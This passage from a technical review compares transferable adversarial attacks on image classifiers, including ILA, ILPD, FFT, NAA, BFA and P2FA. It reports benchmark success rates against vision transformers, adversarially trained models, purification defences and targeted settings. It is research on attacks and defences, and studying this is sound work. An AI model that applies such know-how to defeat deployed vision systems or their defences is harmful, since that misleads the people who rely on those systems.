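TAP and FIA, two hidden-layer attacks that came before ILPD, also don't need a baseline attack. Several later methods also change the hidden features during an otherwise ordinary attack. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* adds random noise to the features, which takes almost no extra computation and works with any gradient-based attack. For targeted attacks, *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) mixes clean features into the hidden layer, as ILPD does, and adds perturbations tailored to the attack.

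Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism of earlier hidden-layer attacks in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*. They argue that the many pixel steps in these attacks amount to a single step in the hidden layer along the direction of feature importance. In FIA, for example, the importance weights never change, so every pixel step pushes the layer the same way. P2FA instead changes the features in the hidden layer several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for an image that produces the changed features.

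Liu and colleagues fault hidden-layer attacks for following only one direction, which is a different objection from Li and colleagues' that ILA strays from its guide. P2FA also returns to two stages, though its first stage works on features instead of pixels. It probably faces the same difficulty as enlarging a fixed guide, since there may be no image within the budget that has the desired features.

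BFA, the strongest hidden-layer attack in a recent benchmark, does use a baseline run. Wang and colleagues tested 17 attacks with special objectives, nearly all of them based on hidden features, for ten steps at a budget of 16/255 with ResNet-50 as the source model. The average success rate was 71.6% for BFA, 69.3% for P2FA and about 63% for ILPD. MI-FGSM, the starting point for most of these attacks, reached 38.3%. The averages include the source model and five defences, so they aren't comparable with the ILPD paper's figures.

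BFA takes its feature weights from the intermediate images of an I-FGSM run, much as ILA++ takes its guide from the steps of a baseline attack. It uses these weights to suppress features specific to the source model and strengthen those that matter to other models. *SMP-Attack* (2025), which extends attacks based on feature importance, also optimises in several stages. An attacker can do well without a separate baseline attack, but the images from one can still help identify which features to attack.

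## Do the gains hold for other goals, newer models and fair comparisons?

Most of the large gains so far come from tests on undefended convolutional networks where any wrong label counts as a success. The attacks do worse against vision transformers and defended models, and when they must make the model output one particular label. Simpler attacks also match them when given the same number of steps and the same image changes.

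### Vision transformers as victims

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on all the others. In the ILPD paper, Li and colleagues included four vision transformers among their 13 ImageNet victims, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the source model and a budget of 8/255. The table gives success rates, and its last row averages those for the seven conventional convolutional victims. That average leaves out ConvNeXt-B, which borrows some design ideas from transformers.

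| Victim | I-FGSM | DI²-FGSM | NAA | ILA++ | ILPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 4.42% | 12.82% | 9.92% | 13.76% | 20.42% |
| DeiT-B | 3.96% | 11.96% | 8.42% | 12.18% | 21.52% |
| Swin-B | 5.16% | 13.92% | 11.56% | 16.50% | 26.88% |
| BEiT-B | 3.84% | 14.12% | 11.36% | 14.94% | 25.12% |
| Four transformers, average | 4.3% | 13.2% | 10.3% | 14.3% | 23.5% |
| Seven convolutional networks, average | 36.4% | 72.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 81.9% |

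Compared with I-FGSM, ILPD cuts the share of images that fail from 63.6% to 18.1% on the convolutional networks, but only from 95.7% to 76.5% on the transformers. These failure rates give a better idea of the difference than the ratios of success rates do. ILPD multiplies the success rate by 5.4 on the transformers and by 2.3 on the convolutional networks, but the ratio is larger on the transformers mostly because I-FGSM rarely works on them.

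A possible reason is that hidden-layer attacks rely on the source and victim models having similar early features. Such similarity is plausible for two convolutional networks, but less so for a ResNet and a transformer.

The architecture can't be the whole explanation, because another attack does much better at the same budget. In the 2023 benchmark, Li and colleagues ran their heavily augmented attack, which has no hidden-layer objective, with ResNet-152 as the source model. It reduced the same four transformers' accuracy to between 35% and 50%. Every victim model had classified the clean images correctly, so the attack fooled the transformers about 54% of the time on average, more than twice ILPD's rate. The two tests used different images and source models, but the choice of source probably matters little here, because the augmented attack reduced its victims' average accuracy to 31.1%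 with ResNet-152 and 35.7% with ResNet-50.

### Transformers as source models

Refinement also works when the source model is a transformer. The benchmark results below give the average accuracy of nine victim models after attacks using plain I-FGSM steps, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Source model | I-FGSM | ILA | ILA++ | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 90.28% | 77.91% | 74.50% | 65.04% |
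| DeiT-B | 90.28% | 80.62% | 80.19% | 69.02% |
| BEiT-B | 89.56% | 78.29% | 77.02% | 66.24% |
| Swin-B | 94.81% | 89.18% | 88.08% | 79.26% |

With ViT-B as the source, ILA++ gains 15.8 points over I-FGSM, almost the same as with ResNet-50, but with Swin-B it gains only 6.7. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share one architecture and differ in how they were trained, yet their gains range from 10.1 to 15.8 points, so an attacker can't predict the gain from the architecture alone.

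NAA beats ILA++ by 9 to 11 points with all four source models, so its large lead isn't limited to ConvNeXt-B. The benchmark doesn't include ILPD.

Attacks also seem to transfer more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than the other way round. Li and colleagues tested both directions by combining their heavy augmentation with SGM, an attack that takes more of its gradient through the skip connections, the direct paths around each block. Five convolutional victims kept accuracies of 28% to 37% when the source was ViT-B, while four transformer victims kept 37% to 48% when the source was ResNet-50. This comparison doesn't involve a guide or a refinement stage, but it suggests that the usual choice of ResNet-50 as the source makes transformers look harder to attack than they are.

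### Defended models

Adversarial training, the best-known defence, trains a network on adversarial images with their correct labels so that small changes to the pixels have less effect. The ILPD paper tested attacks generated on an ordinary ResNet-50 against four networks described as robust.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 11.68% | 10.88% | 9.10% | 10.56% | 10.56% |
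| DI²-FGSM | 15.84% | 34.04% | 9.66% | 11.02% | 17.64% |
| ILA++ | 18.22% | 34.62% | 10.46% | 11.40% | 18.68% |
| NAA | 22.86% | 37.02% | 10.80% | 11.42% | 20.53% |
| ILPD | 25.30% | 50.02% | 11.42% | 11.90% | 24.66% |

On average, ILPD more than doubles the success of I-FGSM on robust models, but the gain varies greatly between networks. EfficientNet-B0 accounts for 69% of the total gain, and ResNet-50 and DeiT-S together account for 6%. On the robust ResNet-50, ILPD gains 2.3 points and ILA++ gains 1.4. On DeiT-S, the best and worst attacks differ by only 1.3 points.

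The "robust" label probably covers quite different levels of protection. An attack that fools EfficientNet-B0 half the time gains almost nothing on two other networks in the same table. The ResNet-50 result is especially informative because the source has the same architecture but was trained differently. Sharing an architecture apparently isn't enough for a hidden-layer push to carry over. The robust network may not use the features that the push disturbs.

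Li and colleagues also tested two defences applied at prediction time. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the label the classifier gives most often. Against a smoothed ResNet-50, ILPD succeeded 12.90% of the time, compared with 11.84% for NAA and 7.20% for I-FGSM. Purification uses a separate network to remove the perturbation before classification. After purification with NRP, ILPD's average success rate was 20.03%, compared with 14.54% for DI²-FGSM and 9.39% for I-FGSM.

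If the purification average covers the same 13 victim models as the main test, NRP removed about 65% of ILPD's successes and 58% of I-FGSM's. ILPD's perturbations would then be no more resistant to purification than I-FGSM's, and ILPD would still lead afterwards because its success rate was much higher before purification.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how differently defences can respond to the same improvement. It uses a larger budget of 16/255 and again ResNet-50 as the source. The GRA attack changes how the gradient is computed and has no hidden-layer objective.

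| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 40.6% | 49.7% |
| HGD (removes noise before classification) | 5.9% | 17.9% | 73.6% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 27.4% | 43.1% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 58.5% | 75.4% |
| DiffPure (another purification method) | 8.7% | 13.3% | 41.3% |

HGD looks like one of the strongest defences against I-FGSM and one of the weakest against GRA. The figures for adversarial training need careful interpretation because the benchmark's success rate counts every misclassified image, including any that the network would have got wrong without an attack. Adversarially trained networks often make more mistakes on clean images, so I-FGSM may not have caused much of the 39.7%. An average over several defences can therefore hide both strong resistance to attack and errors that the attack didn't cause.

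### Attacks that aim for a chosen class

An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the source model classifies the altered picture as "dog" and the victim model classifies it as "frog", but a targeted attack aiming for "dog" fails. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* describes an untargeted attack as one aimed at whichever label is easiest to reach, so a fixed label is at least as hard to reach.

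The baseline attack needs a new loss to aim for a target label. It can lower the cross-entropy for that label, but the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero as the source model becomes confident in the target. The Logit attack instead raises the target's raw score, whose gradient does not depend on the model's confidence. Both attacks tend to need many more steps than an untargeted one.

ILA can keep the same objective for targeted attacks. If a targeted baseline has moved the source's prediction to "dog", then v = φ(x_baseline) − φ(x) points towards features that produce that label. But v may also include changes that only help the image leave its original class on the source, and these may not help produce "dog" on the victim.

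Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT), the method that *Two Heads Are Better Than One* builds on, takes the guide from class scores instead. Zeng, Chen and Peng, in *TA feature FT*, provide the code for the method, which they published in 2024. They use two sets of importance weights for the hidden units:

- aₜ measures how strongly each unit supports the target class, using gradients taken at the baseline's image
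- aₒ measures how strongly each unit supports the original class, using gradients taken at the clean image.

The refinement stage then maximises

φ(x′)·(aₜ − β·aₒ),

where β sets how much the attack suppresses the original class. Because φ(x) is fixed, this is again the same as maximising d·v, with v = aₜ − β·aₒ. The published formula prints the network's final output in place of φ(x′), but a correction in the notes to the code says that it should be the hidden layer's output.

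Suppose the layer has two units, with aₜ = (0.8, 0.6) and aₒ = (0.8, −0.6). The first unit supports both classes, while the second supports the target and counts against the original. With β = 0.2, the setting used in the tests, the guide is (0.64, 0.72). The attack therefore puts more weight on the second unit, although the first has the larger weight in aₜ.

FFT starts from the baseline's image, unlike the 2019 version of ILA. It takes ten steps of one brightness level each, within a budget of 16 levels. A pixel value that the baseline raised by 16 levels therefore stays at least 6 levels above the original, and many of the baseline's pixel changes will survive.

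*Two Heads Are Better Than One* compares FFT with a targeted version of ILA and with its own method, AaF, which averages the images produced during refinement. Three of its four authors also created FFT. The test used 1,000 images and four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and Inception-v3), each used as the source for attacks on the other three. Unrefined attacks ran for 200 steps. Refined attacks ran for 160 steps plus ten of refinement, to keep the running times similar. The table shows targeted success rates averaged over the twelve source-victim pairs.

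| Baseline loss | No refinement | ILA | FFT | AaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.84% | 16.95% | 19.55% | 24.64% |
| Logit | 21.65% | 26.33% | 27.68% | 30.43% |

Refinement also helps attacks that aim for a chosen class, and the original ILA guide provides about three quarters of FFT's gain. The baselines already used momentum, random resizing and shifting, so refinement adds to the gains from augmentation. In the 2023 benchmark's untargeted results, however, ILA++ added almost nothing to a more heavily augmented attack. The difference may be because targeted attacks leave far more room for improvement.

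Success rates vary widely around the averages. With the Logit baseline, AaF reached 78.6% when ResNet-50 attacked DenseNet121 but only 2.1% when VGG16 attacked Inception-v3. The budget matters as much as the choice of models. In a separate test with ten target classes and ResNet-50 as the source, halving the budget from 16 levels to 8 cut the same combination's success from 78.8% to 44.8% on DenseNet121 and from 23.2% to 2.7% on Inception-v3.

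Zeng and colleagues warn that the baseline, not FFT, mainly determines the strength of the final attack. Their results with ResNet-50 as the source support this:

| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet121 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.9% | 44.9% | 30.5% |
| Cross-entropy, then FFT | 9.0% | 60.4% | 49.3% |
| Logit | 9.1% | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| Logit, then FFT | 15.8% | 75.3% | 64.1% |

Changing the loss in the baseline helps more than refining the old baseline, on all three victims. Changing the source model can help even more. When *Two Heads Are Better Than One* used a ResNet-50 with very mild adversarial training, unrefined Logit images fooled Inception-v3 26.1% of the time, compared with 9.1% from the ordinary ResNet-50. Refining with FFT added 5.9 points. On DenseNet121, however, FFT weakened the attack with four of the five baselines tested, while ILA's results with those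 four stayed within about a point of the unrefined ones.

Targeted transfer remains an open problem. In *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient Competition* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues still described success rates as low and attributed this to differences between models' features and decision boundaries.

### Equal steps, tuning and augmentation

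DI²-FGSM and ILA++ nearly tied in the ILPD paper's main ImageNet test, but their results differed by victim. ILA++ did better on nine of the 13 victims, usually by a small margin but by 8.4 points on ResNet-152. DI²-FGSM did better on the other four, DenseNet-121, WRN-101, RepVGG-B1 and VGG-19, by 1.3 to 5.5 points. Still, an attacker who can't test the victim has little reason to prefer ILA++ over DI²-FGSM, which uses random resizing and padding and requires no guide or choice of layer.

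The 2023 benchmark tests how the ranking changes when every method starts from a stronger attack. The table compares average accuracy over ten source models at 8/255, first with plain I-FGSM steps and then with the heavily augmented attack. Lower accuracy again means a stronger attack.

| Hidden-layer method | With I-FGSM | With the augmented attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| TAP | 91.25% | 51.54% |
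| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |

With I-FGSM, NAA ranks first among the eight gradient-based methods that run on all ten sources, 7.2 points ahead of ILA++ in second place, and ILA ranks fourth. With the augmented attack, NAA falls 1.1 points behind ILA++, and FIA makes the attack much worse. Of these four methods, only ILA++ still helps on average, but its gain is small given that it adds a second stage.

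Some methods outside the ILA family still clearly improved on the augmented attack alone. MoreBayesian, which fine-tunes the source model so that its weights represent a range of plausible networks, reduced victim accuracy from 35.70% to 27.09% with ResNet-50 as the source. LinBP performed poorly with many source models, but with ConvNeXt-B it reduced accuracy from 33.64% to 18.81%. SE, which works only on transformer-like models, reduced accuracy from 36.58% to 18.61% with DeiT-B. These gains are many times larger than ILA++'s average gain, although each comes from a single source model.

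They also applied each victim's normal preprocessing, such as resizing and centre-cropping, which can disturb a perturbation. For I-FGSM images from ResNet-50, this raised average victim accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. Many earlier tests fed the images straight into the victim, so they probably overstated the attacks' success slightly. The ILPD paper's tests likewise used 224×224-pixel images without cropping.

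The four researchers behind the benchmark had also created MoreBayesian, so their praise for it needs more caution than their results for ILA++, which they had no obvious reason to understate.

### The newest benchmarks

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), other researchers also concluded that attacks had been compared unfairly. They evaluated 23 attacks against 11 defences, including Google's commercial image-recognition service. Among attacks that alter the input image, the early DI method beat its successors when each was allowed the same number of altered copies. The later methods had apparently gained much of their advantage from extra copies, so ILA++'s tie with DI²-FGSM is less disappointing than it first appears.

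Wang and colleagues cover more than a hundred attacks and report that some methods fail to beat established baselines under equal settings. Their tests use 1,000 images, ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table repeats the averages given earlier and adds variance tuning and GRA, which have no hidden-layer objective.

| Attack | Main change | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 38.3% |
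| Variance tuning with momentum | Gradients from nearby images | 52.7% |
| ILPD | Hidden-layer objective | about 63% |
| GRA | Gradient calculation | 67.9% |
| P2FA | Hidden-layer objective | 69.3% |
| BFA | Hidden-layer objective | 71.6% |

Hidden-layer attacks are therefore still competitive, but ILPD is no longer the best of them, and an attack that does not act on the hidden layers can beat it. The GRA results also show that transformers become much more vulnerable at this larger budget. Images made on ResNet-50 with GRA fooled ViT 46.3% of the time and Swin 70.9%, compared with 7.5% and 15.7% for I-FGSM.

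The comparison gives each method the same number of steps but not necessarily the same amount of computation, because a step can require more than one gradient, as in variance tuning. If GRA computes many gradients per step and ILPD only one, ILPD could be the better choice for an attacker with limited time.

Wang and colleagues also review tasks beyond image classification only briefly, and they leave out combinations of attacks from different categories. A high rank in their benchmark therefore doesn't show that BFA or P2FA would improve an attack that already uses heavy augmentation. In the 2023 benchmark, NAA had the best average until Li and colleagues tested the methods in combination with heavy augmentation.
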